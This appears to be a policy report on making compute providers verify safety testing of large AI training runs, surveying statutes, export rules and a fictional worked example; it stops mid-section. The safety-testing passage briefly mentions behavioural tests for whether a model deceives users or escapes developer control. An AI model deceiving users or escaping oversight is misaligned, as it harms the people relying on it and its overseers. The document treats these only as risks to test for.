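# Requiring compute and cloud providers to verify the safety testing of large AI training runs

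## Compute providers, large training runs and safety tests

Developers train the largest AI models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, and many rent those chips from other companies, called compute providers ("compute" means computing power). A compute provider knows who its customers are, meters their use for billing, and can cut them off. Some researchers have therefore proposed that governments enlist compute providers in enforcing AI rules, much as they enlist banks against money laundering. In a demanding version of the idea, a provider would have to check that a developer had safety-tested a very large model, and withhold service if the developer could not show that it had.

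### Training runs, chips and clusters

A current AI model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, often hundreds of billions of them. A training run is the computation that sets these numbers. A program works through a very large body of text, images or other data, repeatedly comparing the model's output with the data and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Running the finished model to produce answers is called inference. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's life into development, when people design, train and enhance it, and deployment, when many copies of it can run at once. Enhancement includes fine-tuning (more training on narrower data) and reinforcement learning (more training on scored outputs). When the paper was written, the main training run took more computation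 than any other step in development.

The size of a run has a unit, the FLOP, or floating-point operation: roughly, one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s, with the stroke, means operations per second and measures how fast hardware works. The two differ as distance differs from speed. A simple product connects them:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

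Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from one another. A chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s and a utilisation of 40%, both round figures, would take about 7,900 years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which California's law begins to apply. Thirty thousand such chips would take a little over three months, or less than ten days for a run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. Runs of either size are deliberate and need far more computing power than a desktop computer has.

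Large training runs use AI accelerators, chips that perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind. A node is a single computer, usually containing several accelerators. Linked nodes working on one job form a cluster, and a data centre houses clusters and supplies them with power, cooling and network connections. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, a study of what compute providers could do for regulators, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) noted that training a large system at the time required chips in one physical place.

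A developer can rent a cluster from a cloud company, which owns and runs the hardware and gives the customer remote access. It can also lease space and power in somebody else's data centre and install its own chips, or have a partner build and equip a site for its sole use. Some developers own both the data centres and the chips, as Meta largely did when Heim and colleagues wrote. Heim and colleagues also count a company that supplies its own AI division as a compute provider, because they think a large technology firm should not escape a rule by labelling its usage "internal". Including these companies matters a great deal, since the split between rented and owned hardware determines how often the provider and the developer are different companies.

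### What safety testing is, and who must do it

Safety testing includes capability, behavioural and adversarial tests. Capability tests measure what a malicious user could do with a model. For example, testers set it tasks involved in making a biological weapon, or have it try to break into a simulated computer network. Behavioural tests put the model in situations where it might deceive its users or escape their control, and record what it does. In adversarial tests, or red-teaming, testers try to trick the model into giving help it should refuse. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes similar dangers in its definition of "catastrophic risk": expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; and a model's escape from the control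 of its developer or user, where any of these could contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of damage.

Developers can test checkpoints (copies of the model's parameters saved partway through training), and they can test the finished model before release, before their own staff start using it widely, and again after a substantial modification. A provider that had to check for testing before a run began could see at most a testing plan or the results for an earlier model, because the new model would not exist yet. Developers get results for the model itself only when much or all of the computation is over. Refusing service at that point would affect the rest of the run, the model's deployment or the developer's next project.

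As of late 2026, developers of the largest models have legal duties in the EU and California, and will soon have them in New York. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act (ai-act-law.eu) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers of such models must evaluate them, test them adversarially, assess and mitigate risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft, according to *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (The Star, 2025). They must also notify the European Commission when they know they are developing such a model. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, demand access to a model for its own evaluation, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to its *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to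 AI Act obligations*. California's law, in force since 1 January 2026 according to The National Law Review, has a threshold of 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties apply only to developers whose corporate group took in more than $500 million in the preceding year, under the definitions in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risk and, by the time they release a new model, summarise their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, Public.Law). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two thresholds and imposes nearly the same duties, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to *New York Finalizes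 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

(EU texts call the company that develops a model its "provider". That company is the developer in the sense used here, and may own no hardware at all.)

The tenfold gap between the thresholds affects how many models the rules cover. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the EU's threshold within months and reported that the Commission had not committed to changing it (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The duties also differ. The EU requires evaluation and adversarial testing, while the California and New York statutes let large developers choose their tests but require them to describe how they assess catastrophic risk, do what they have described, and publish summaries.

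Developers mostly test their own models and bring in outsiders when they see fit. Lawmakers have been gradually moving away from that arrangement, though unevenly. The California bill at one stage required independent audits from 2030, but its sponsors dropped that requirement to meet opposition, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Illinois went further with its act of July 2026, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the date the audit requirement takes effect. The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the act, which is different from testing the model.

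California has created a voluntary scheme for accrediting outside assessors of AI systems, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, an announcement from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed making third-party oversight mandatory, but this remains a proposal (Rubio-Licht, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*, 2026). In the EU, the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, including questions about independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

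### Why regulators might turn to compute providers

Nearly all of this relies on developers' own reports. The California and New York statutes forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but they excuse statements made reasonably and in good faith, and they let developers redact trade secrets. Heim and colleagues start from this weakness, arguing that companies have growing incentives to obscure their results and that governments have few practical ways to catch those that do. An undeclared 10^26 run would be hard to detect from the developer's own paperwork.

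One old remedy is to enlist a private company by law as a regulatory intermediary, which checks on others because it already does business with them. Airlines must maintain security plans, keep passenger records, verify identities and refuse boarding in specified cases. Banks must identify their customers, keep records and act against illicit money flows. Some countries make telephone and internet companies retain data on their customers' activities for a set period. Heim and colleagues treat compute providers as intermediaries too, and point out that laws already require these providers to detect and report child sexual abuse material.

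Compute providers would have a simpler job if they only had to ask for a test certificate than if they had to judge a developer's testing themselves. A test certificate is a statement by an authorised body that specified tests were carried out on a specified model. Asking for one would be like the work of an airline check-in clerk, who compares a face with a government-issued passport and doesn't need to assess the traveller's character. Judging the testing would be more like a bank's work in deciding whether a pattern of payments looks suspicious, which takes staff and judgement and produces many mistakes. It could be even harder for compute providers, which may not understand safety testing as well as banks understand money.

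Sastry and colleagues give four reasons to focus on suppliers of computing power rather than suppliers of data or employers of researchers. Compute is detectable because frontier training takes thousands of chips in a large building that uses a lot of electricity. It is excludable because a chip is a physical object that its owner can stop others from using, whereas anyone with a copy of an algorithm, a dataset or a set of trained weights can pass it on at almost no cost. It is quantifiable because people can count chips and operations. Its supply is concentrated because a handful of companies dominate the design of AI chips, their fabrication and the lithography machines that fabrication depends on. The market for renting out computing power has consolidated as well, and Heim and colleagues observe that far fewer companies can host a frontier training run than can run a bank.

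California law requires the Department of Technology, when it reviews the state's thresholds each year, to consider whether parties other than the developer could verify who is covered. Compute providers are an obvious candidate.

All four are properties of hardware. They help a regulator detect and stop a very large training run, but they don't show whether the resulting model is dangerous. Sastry and colleagues concede that better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less computation, that some narrow models may be dangerous at small scale, and that controls on compute give people a reason to evade them. The co-authors also disagree widely about which of the mechanisms they describe, if any, would be desirable.

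### Securer, record keeper, verifier, enforcer

In March 2024, Heim and colleagues grouped the possible actions of compute providers into four roles. They offered the scheme to start a debate and said it was not a finished policy blueprint.

As *securer*, a provider protects the developer's model and data from theft and sabotage with locks and guards, up-to-date firmware, firewalls, and barriers between different customers' work. Large providers already do much of this. Heim and colleagues judged that providers' usual security is adequate against opportunistic attackers if customers also invest in their own, but inadequate against expert and persistent attackers. Of the four roles, this role has the least to do with testing.

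As a *record keeper*, a provider collects and stores information on who its customers are and how much compute they use, most of which it needs for billing anyway. Governments could use these records to follow trends in AI development, link an account to a real legal entity, and reconstruct events after an accident. A record keeper does not have to examine its records. Heim and colleagues treat reporting to a government as a separate duty, which the law might impose only when there is a warrant or a very large run.

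A *verifier* does examine them. It confirms the customer's identity, infers what kind of work the hardware is doing (such as training or inference) and estimates how many operations the work has used. If a customer says it is training several small models, none of which reaches a legal threshold, the provider can compare that claim with the pattern of use and report a mismatch to the regulator. Heim and colleagues thought these checks feasible or likely feasible for large workloads, using data that providers mostly hold already. They thought a provider could not check anything that depends on the contents of the work, such as which data went into training, without direct access to the customer's code or data. They hoped that "confidential computing", in which protected hardware lets a customer prove a fact about a workload without revealing the rest, might one day change this.

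The *enforcer* restricts service. In the simplest case, a provider declines to supply compute above a threshold until the developer proves it has taken the required steps, such as notifying the government or obtaining an approval. It might also slow a workload during an inquiry, or close the account. Closing an account is technically easy, and providers do it routinely. Blocking one model while the customer's other work continues also requires access to code or data. Heim and colleagues wanted to keep enforcement separate from verification, since a provider may have to act on police intelligence that its own checks missed, and a violation it discovers may call only for a report to the regulator, without interrupting service.

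### Three meanings of "verifying safety testing"

Suppose a developer says it has tested whether its new model would help someone build a biological weapon, and that the model passed. Someone verifying this claim could be checking any of three things.

*Did a test take place?* This is a question of historical fact: whether somebody ran a particular set of tasks, on some date, on the same model that the developer then released. Logs, signed records or a witness could in principle settle it without expertise in biology. Of the three questions, it is the most natural for a compute provider to take on, yet Heim and colleagues list it among the things a provider could not confirm from the outside, because whether a customer has run a given evaluation depends on the contents of the workload.

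A good safety test would reveal a danger if the model posed one. Whether it would depends on the tasks, the testers' effort, and whether they had the model with its safeguards removed. Fifty multiple-choice questions completed in an afternoon count as a test, but they may reveal little about what the model could do for a determined person with laboratory access, several weeks and repeated attempts. Judging the quality of a test takes specialists, who disagree with one another.

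A sound test might show that a model helps a novice more than a search engine would but less than a trained colleague would. Whether that result is acceptable depends on how much risk a society will bear for the model's benefits, which can't be settled by measurement. The California and New York statutes leave large developers to define and publish their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In the EU, the Commission can overrule a developer's judgement by requiring it to reduce a risk or asking it to withdraw the model from the market.

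## Duties that governments have placed on compute providers or proposed

No government appears to require compute providers to check whether a customer has tested its model for safety, or whether the testing was adequate. Existing duties, and nearly all proposed ones, concern the customer's identity, how much computing power it can access, and where its parent company is headquartered. Most of these measures come from the United States, and most failed. The main one in force, an export rule of November 2026, is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad. It has little to do with safety testing, but it makes companies look into customers they have never dealt with, and it counts against them if they can't get answers. A duty to verify testing would probably need similar provisions.

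### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, had to give the Commerce Department details of the training, their security measures and the results of their red-team tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. A cluster counted if its machines sat in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. A hundred thousand chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each would reach that figure, and at 40% utilisation they would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

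Officials could have compared the two sets of reports. If an owner reported a new cluster of that size but no developer reported a training run on it, officials would have had reason to ask what it was for. The owner did not see the developers' reports, and its duty ended once it had reported the cluster's location and size.

Under the Defense Production Act, a wilful failure to comply can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, proposed requiring both kinds of report every quarter. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule.

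### The customer-identification proposal of January 2024

The same order told the Commerce Department to write rules for rented computing power, and the department published a proposal on 29 January 2024. The proposal would also implement an order that President Trump issued in January 2021, on the last full day of his first term. That order called for identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies, because foreign hackers were renting servers in the United States and abandoning them before investigators could trace them.

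The proposal covered every American company that sells infrastructure as a service, meaning computing power, storage and networks on which customers run their own software. Each company would have had to keep a written identification programme and collect every customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses. It would also have had to find out whether the customer or its real owners were foreign, verify the identity of those who were, ensure that its foreign resellers did the same, and certify its programme to the department every year.

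A provider would also have had fifteen days to report any transaction in which a foreign customer trained, or could train, a large model capable of aiding malicious cyber activity. The executive order's interim definition covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster of the size described above. The report would have identified the customer, estimated the number of operations, and given the expected dates of the run and some details of the hardware and the customer's cybersecurity. It would not have had to mention safety tests. The duty covered only foreign customers, so a provider would not have had to report a 10^26 run for an American firm.

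The proposal rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. A wilful violation of the act can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to twenty years in prison. Other violations can bring a civil fine of up to $250,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and the department had not issued a final rule when President Biden left office. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 removed the instruction behind the training reports but left the 2021 order on identity checks in force. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule since.

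### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Most of the bill dealt with developers, but one section, which would have become section 22604 of the Business and Professions Code, placed duties on anyone operating a computing cluster. The bill defined a computing cluster using the federal order's figures for speed and networking. The duties applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model", which in the bill's first years meant a model that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

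The operator would have needed written procedures for finding out who a prospective customer was, how it was paying and what it wanted the cluster for, and for assessing whether it meant to train a covered model. Each time the customer came back for as much computing power, the operator would have had to validate this information and repeat the assessment. It would also have had to record the IP addresses and times of the customer's access, keep its records for seven years, give them to the attorney general on request, and be able to promptly shut down all the resources the customer was using to train or run models. A first violation could have cost up to $50,000 and a later one up to $100,000, with a ceiling of $10 million for related violations.

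Of all these instruments, SB 1047 came closest to the duty this report examines. It covered both American and foreign customers. It enabled an operator to know that a covered run was coming and to stop it, and another part of the bill gave the customer a legal duty to test. But the operator did not have to ask whether the customer had met that duty, and the section on operators specified no circumstances in which an operator had to use its shutdown power.

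In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly that a law based on model size and cost could give the public false comfort about smaller models. He did not single out section 22604, which covered computing clusters. The Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which he signed a year later, has no equivalent section.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week, the Biden administration turned to export law with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule, published in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025, would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with large exceptions. Eighteen allies and partners could receive chips freely, and a buyer elsewhere could receive a limited quantity each year without a licence (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence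 "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025).

Companies that wanted to build large data centres abroad could apply for a standing authorisation, which came with reporting duties and limits on where they could put their chips. Holders of the broadest authorisation had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. These conditions applied directly to compute providers, but mainly governed where the hardware was located.

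The rule also briefly applied American export controls to models themselves, based on the size of their training runs. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with 10^26 or more operations.

Most of the rule's requirements were due to begin on 15 May 2025. That month BIS announced that it would not enforce them, and it never did. The formal repeal came in the November 2026 rule, which removed the control on weights, the exceptions for allies and small orders, and the data-centre authorisations, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS kept other parts, including its claim to control advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The new rule also measures capacity instead of training runs. It counts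 the chips a customer can access, regardless of how much the customer computes on them.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

By the mid-2020s a company with headquarters in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips, but it could apparently rent time on them in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recalls how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose to become leading importers of AI chips, as data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers. BIS issued the new rule to close that route. (An executive order has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage, so the text speaks of "SI models".)

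Accounts of the rule give different dates because BIS released it in stages. The press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November and names the Treasury Department and the National Security Council as the rule's authors. BIS filed the text for public inspection on 16 November, and the Federal Register published it on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Only the publication date has legal force, because the rule's text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), makes it effective on publication. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies before BIS takes comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

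#### Who needs a licence, and when

The central provision, a new section of the export regulations (15 CFR 744.24), requires a company to get a licence before it exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre that gives certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, is a measure of a chip's peak speed. Twelve million is the total for about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far too few to finish a 10^26 FLOP run in any useful time. The foreign companies are those headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", a list of countries under American arms embargoes that includes China, Russia and Iran.

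The duty continues after the chips are delivered, because BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a new transfer, even if the chips stay in the same rack with the same owner. A data centre that bought its hardware lawfully may therefore need a licence before it signs a large Chinese customer. The requirement applies to whoever possesses the hardware, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) finds no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies. BIS will consider licence applications case by case.

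As National Law Review points out, the rule by its terms does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in data centres inside the United States, because those chips have never left the country.

#### What counts as knowledge

American export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable. A seller could still try to avoid liability by learning as little as possible, so BIS has said that it expects sellers to collect information about the data centre's own know-your-customer checks, including whether people or companies in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, the regulations presume that the seller knows of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead.

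The chip seller checks the data centre's procedures, and the data centre checks its customers. Sellers must also keep records of what they learn. When they ship without a licence, they must warn the buyer that a later change of use would need one, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

This presumption may be the most useful part of the rule for verifying safety tests. A compute provider can seldom prove what a customer is doing, and the rule does not require it to. A missing answer is enough to delay the transaction. A regulator could treat a missing test certificate the same way.

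#### The customer's customers

BIS explains in the preamble that access "for" a restricted company includes access through a third party. This includes cases where a data centre serves an unrestricted customer that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in such training, or provides models to such a company.

Suppose a distributor wants to sell Nvidia servers to a data-centre company in Japan. One of the company's customers is a Dutch software firm training a model under contract for a manufacturer headquartered in Shenzhen. If the Dutch firm has access to more than 12 million TPP for that work, the distributor needs a licence once it knows of the contract or is aware that one is highly probable, even though no Chinese company appears on the customer list. To find out whether such a contract exists, the Japanese company has to ask the Dutch firm about its clients. Herbert Smith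 Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may give operators no right to this information, and that both layers of contract may need rewriting.

The words "providing models to" have the broadest scope. Read literally, they could cover a firm that rents chips to train a model for its own purposes and then sells a Chinese client access to it. It is hard to tell from the text how much of that firm's computing power would count toward the threshold.

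#### Adding up the capacity

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centres", which share resources and workloads over physical or digital connections. An operator therefore cannot stay below it by giving a Chinese customer 7 million TPP at each of two linked sites. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds that the rule does not settle whether an operator must combine the capacity of two unrelated Chinese customers who each rent 7 million TPP at the same site.

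Under one exception, an operator may serve a restricted company without a licence if the computing power goes only to a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that ranks products in an online shop, and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must do nothing else and may not generate new content. Anyone relying on the exception has to be sure what the customer is running, but Heim and colleagues thought a provider could not establish this without access to the customer's code or data. BIS has not solved this problem, so the operator will probably have to rely on the customer's word and a contract.

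#### Ninety days to obtain a licence

Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies have ninety days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Applying by then is not enough, so operators depend on how quickly BIS processes applications. The rule does not define "significant volume" for this purpose, though WilmerHale thinks BIS probably had the 12 million threshold in mind.

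The stated consequence of missing the deadline is "future export restrictions". Violations of the rule also carry the ordinary penalties of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A wilful breach can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to twenty years in prison. The maximum civil fine is $300,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Since several hundred AI chips cost many millions of dollars, the maximum will usually be twice the value of the transaction.

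BIS can also cut a company off from American technology by putting it on the Entity List, a list of foreign companies that need a licence to receive that technology. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 23 November the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian companies to the list, including Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

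BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. It already requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, but excludes companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent. Suppliers relying on that exclusion must report to BIS monthly.

### Whether BIS had the power to do this

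For years BIS told cloud companies that renting out computing power was not an export. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) traces this position to a 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that a provider of computing capacity was not the exporter of data that a customer produced with it. Opinions in 2011 and 2014 built on that conclusion. BIS reasoned that a provider sends the user no goods, software or technology, since the chip stays where it is and the user receives only the results.

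BIS now has two arguments that its controls reach rented compute. The first is that, under the text of the export regulations, a change in an item's end use within a foreign country can count as a transfer. On this view, a data centre that turns its chips over to a Chinese customer has changed their end use, and BIS is regulating chips, as it always has. The second concerns an older control, from October 2023, on exports "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS maintains in the preamble that those words have always covered chips sent to a third country if a restricted company was the main remote user, with more than half of the data centre's total computing power. It advises companies that broke the older control under this reading to report themselves.

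The 50% test can apply to sites too small for the new threshold. A data centre with 500 H100 chips falls below 12 million TPP, but if a Chinese company uses 300 of them, BIS would say the chips needed a licence. The companies concerned had reason to think no licence was needed. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments contestable, and National Law Review notes that BIS said in 2025 it would not enforce restrictions that would have limited such rentals.

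The best evidence against BIS's authority is that it had asked Congress for this power. It supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the 2018 statute to cover remote access. Dave McCormick, a Senate sponsor of the bill, said that BIS had no authority under existing law to require a licence. WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether the statute supports every part of the rule.

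Some parts of the rule look legally safer than others. A licence requirement for a seller shipping chips to a known customer is an ordinary export control, even if the reason for it is new. A duty on an operator whose chips never move is harder to fit into a law about exports. The ninety-day requirement is the most open to legal challenge, because it applies to arrangements that predate the rule, and WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify the prohibition from which the licence would release them. Even so, a court challenge would not be easy, because the 2018 statute exempts export controls from the usual law on judicial review of agency decisions. This leaves mainly constitutional claims and claims that BIS exceeded its powers outright.

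The Remote Access Security Act would remove most of the doubt. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, after an earlier version stalled in the Senate in 2024. In March the Senate's banking committee was still considering it, and it had not become law by 18 November. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse.

The bill would let BIS require licences when a foreign person uses controlled items remotely over a network, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. That could include a foreign customer renting chips inside the United States, which the November rule leaves out. The bill would not impose any duties itself.

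Unusually, the Senate version mentions remote access for training models that could help someone design, acquire or use weapons of mass destruction, or that could carry out offensive cyber operations. Capability tests measure whether a model can do these things, so if Congress adopted that wording, BIS might eventually need test results to apply it. The bill does not assign that work to compute providers.

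### Other bills in Congress, and EU law

Members of Congress are also trying to add limits on remote access to the annual defence bill. The revised AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them, and leaders of both parties in the House have supported adding chip restrictions to the final defence bill, according to Lau and colleagues. These restrictions also depend on nationality. Under pressure from the same lawmakers, Nvidia has announced that it will require some overseas cloud companies to verify the location of its chips. A dominant chip seller can evidently impose duties on compute providers by contract, without a law.

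The safety bills target developers. Rep. Lori Trahan has been reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news outlet Transformer in December 2026, all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

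Compute providers have no evident role in any of this. With evaluators on site, a regulator has less need for an intermediary to confirm whether a test took place. It would still need a way to find a developer that had not come forward, and a provider's records could help with that. None of the three bills is law, and their texts are still changing.

The EU's AI Act puts its testing duties on the developer, who must also state in the technical documentation how much computation the training took. A company that only rents out the chips has no duty to confirm that figure. Other EU laws bind cloud and data-centre companies, most notably the NIS2 Directive, which requires them to manage cybersecurity risks and report serious incidents. These duties match the role Heim and colleagues call "securer", and they apply regardless of what customers train.

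### How close any of these duties comes to safety testing

All the duties on compute providers described here concern identity, capacity, nationality or, at most, the general purpose of the work. Under Executive Order 14110, the government collected test results from developers rather than compute providers. SB 1047 gave operators the means to stop a run but did not require them to ask about tests. The November 2026 rule has the strongest enforcement method and uses it to trace ownership.

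The nearest precedent seems to be a Chinese requirement for app stores. China's rules on "deep synthesis", the software behind deepfakes and other generated media, took effect in January 2023 and require app stores to verify that such apps have completed their security assessments and government filings. App stores can do this because the state has defined the assessment and keeps a register of filings that they can check. Compute providers in the United States and Europe have no such record, and until someone creates one, a law requiring them to verify safety testing would leave them to judge the developer's evidence themselves.

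The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Who must act | Trigger | What they check or report | Maximum penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (cluster reports) | Owners and builders of clusters | 10^20 operations per second | Location and computing power | $10,000 or a year in prison | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Proposed customer-identification rule | US cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Foreign accounts; large training runs by foreign customers | Identity and real owners; size and dates of the run | $1 million and 20 years in prison | Proposed in January 2024; apparently never final |
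| SB 1047, section 22604 | Operators of clusters of 10^20 operations per second | Use of enough compute to train a covered model | Identity, purpose, intention to train; ability to shut down | $50,000, then $100,000; $10 million in total for related violations | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Exporters of chips and of closed model weights | Most chip exports; weights of models from 10^26 operations | Licence, or authorised data-centre status with reports | Export-law penalties | BIS never enforced it and repealed it in November 2026 |
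| 15 CFR 744.24 | Chip sellers and foreign data centres | More than 12 million TPP for companies from China, Macau and other listed countries | Customers' ownership, and their own customers | $1 million and 20 years in prison; Entity List | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Nobody until BIS writes rules | Risky remote access by a foreign person | For BIS to decide | Export-law penalties | Passed the House; not law |
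| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Developers | Varies | No evident duty on compute providers | Varies | Not law |
| EU AI Act | Developers | 10^25 FLOP | No duty on compute providers to check customers' models | 3% of the developer's turnover | In force |

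## How a duty to verify safety testing would work, step by step

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) contains the closest existing design for a duty to verify safety testing. It proposes that American compute providers copy the know-your-customer (KYC) checks that banks carry out before serving somebody. Most of the scheme concerns who the customer is, but Egan and Heim add that if Congress made AI companies' voluntary safety promises compulsory, providers could ask for confirmation that a customer was keeping them before granting access. This section develops that suggestion into a full duty and follows one order for compute through it.

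Suppose a fictional developer, Larkfield, wants to rent 40,000 chips for 120 days from a fictional provider, Tarn Cloud. If each chip peaks at 10^15 FLOP/s and utilisation is 40%, the cluster performs about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP a day. Larkfield plans a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which will take about 87 days and leave 33 for experiments and tests. A fictional law covers runs above 10^26 FLOP. It requires Larkfield to notify a regulator, file a test plan, test the model at set points and obtain a test certificate, and it requires Tarn to check that Larkfield has done these things.

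| When | What Tarn receives | What Tarn decides |
|---|---|---|
| Before signing | Larkfield's registration, directors, owners and purpose | Whether to take the customer |
| Before handing over the cluster | A declaration of the run, the regulator's receipt for the notice, and the certifier's confirmation that it has accepted a test plan | Whether to give Larkfield access |
| Day 36 (5 × 10^25 FLOP) | Confirmation of the first round of tests | Whether to continue or hold |
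| Day 58 (8 × 10^25 FLOP) | Confirmation of the second round | Whether to continue or hold |
| Day 87 (1.2 × 10^26 FLOP) | Confirmation of the tests due before Larkfield's staff use the model widely | Whether Larkfield keeps the cluster |
| Before release | The test certificate | Whether to supply chips for serving the public, hold the order, or refuse it |

### The identity check

Egan and Heim's list of documents is similar to what a bank requires when a company opens an account. Tarn would collect proof of incorporation, a tax number, and the names of directors, senior managers and board members. For each beneficial owner, meaning a person who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it, Tarn would need a date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number. It would compare all this with government registries and sanctions lists, and ask what the chips are for and whether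 Larkfield will sublet them. Tarn should ask more questions if, for example, the source of Larkfield's money is unclear or Larkfield requests far more computing power than today's leading models need.

This is probably the easiest step, because an order for 40,000 chips goes through a sales team, which will have checked whether the customer can pay before committing the hardware.

The identity check can still fail. If five partners each own 20% of the firm, they all fall below the ownership threshold, and Tarn has to find out who actually controls it. Larkfield may also be a respectable company training the model for somebody else. A mistake here undermines every later step, because a certificate is worthless if it doesn't name the company using the chips.

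### The declaration and the notice

Larkfield next declares the size, dates and site of the run, and shows Tarn a receipt to prove that it has told the regulator, as Heim and colleagues suggested. Tarn compares the receipt with the order. A clerk can do this in minutes if the regulator keeps an online register, but almost anyone could forge the receipt if Larkfield only forwards a document.

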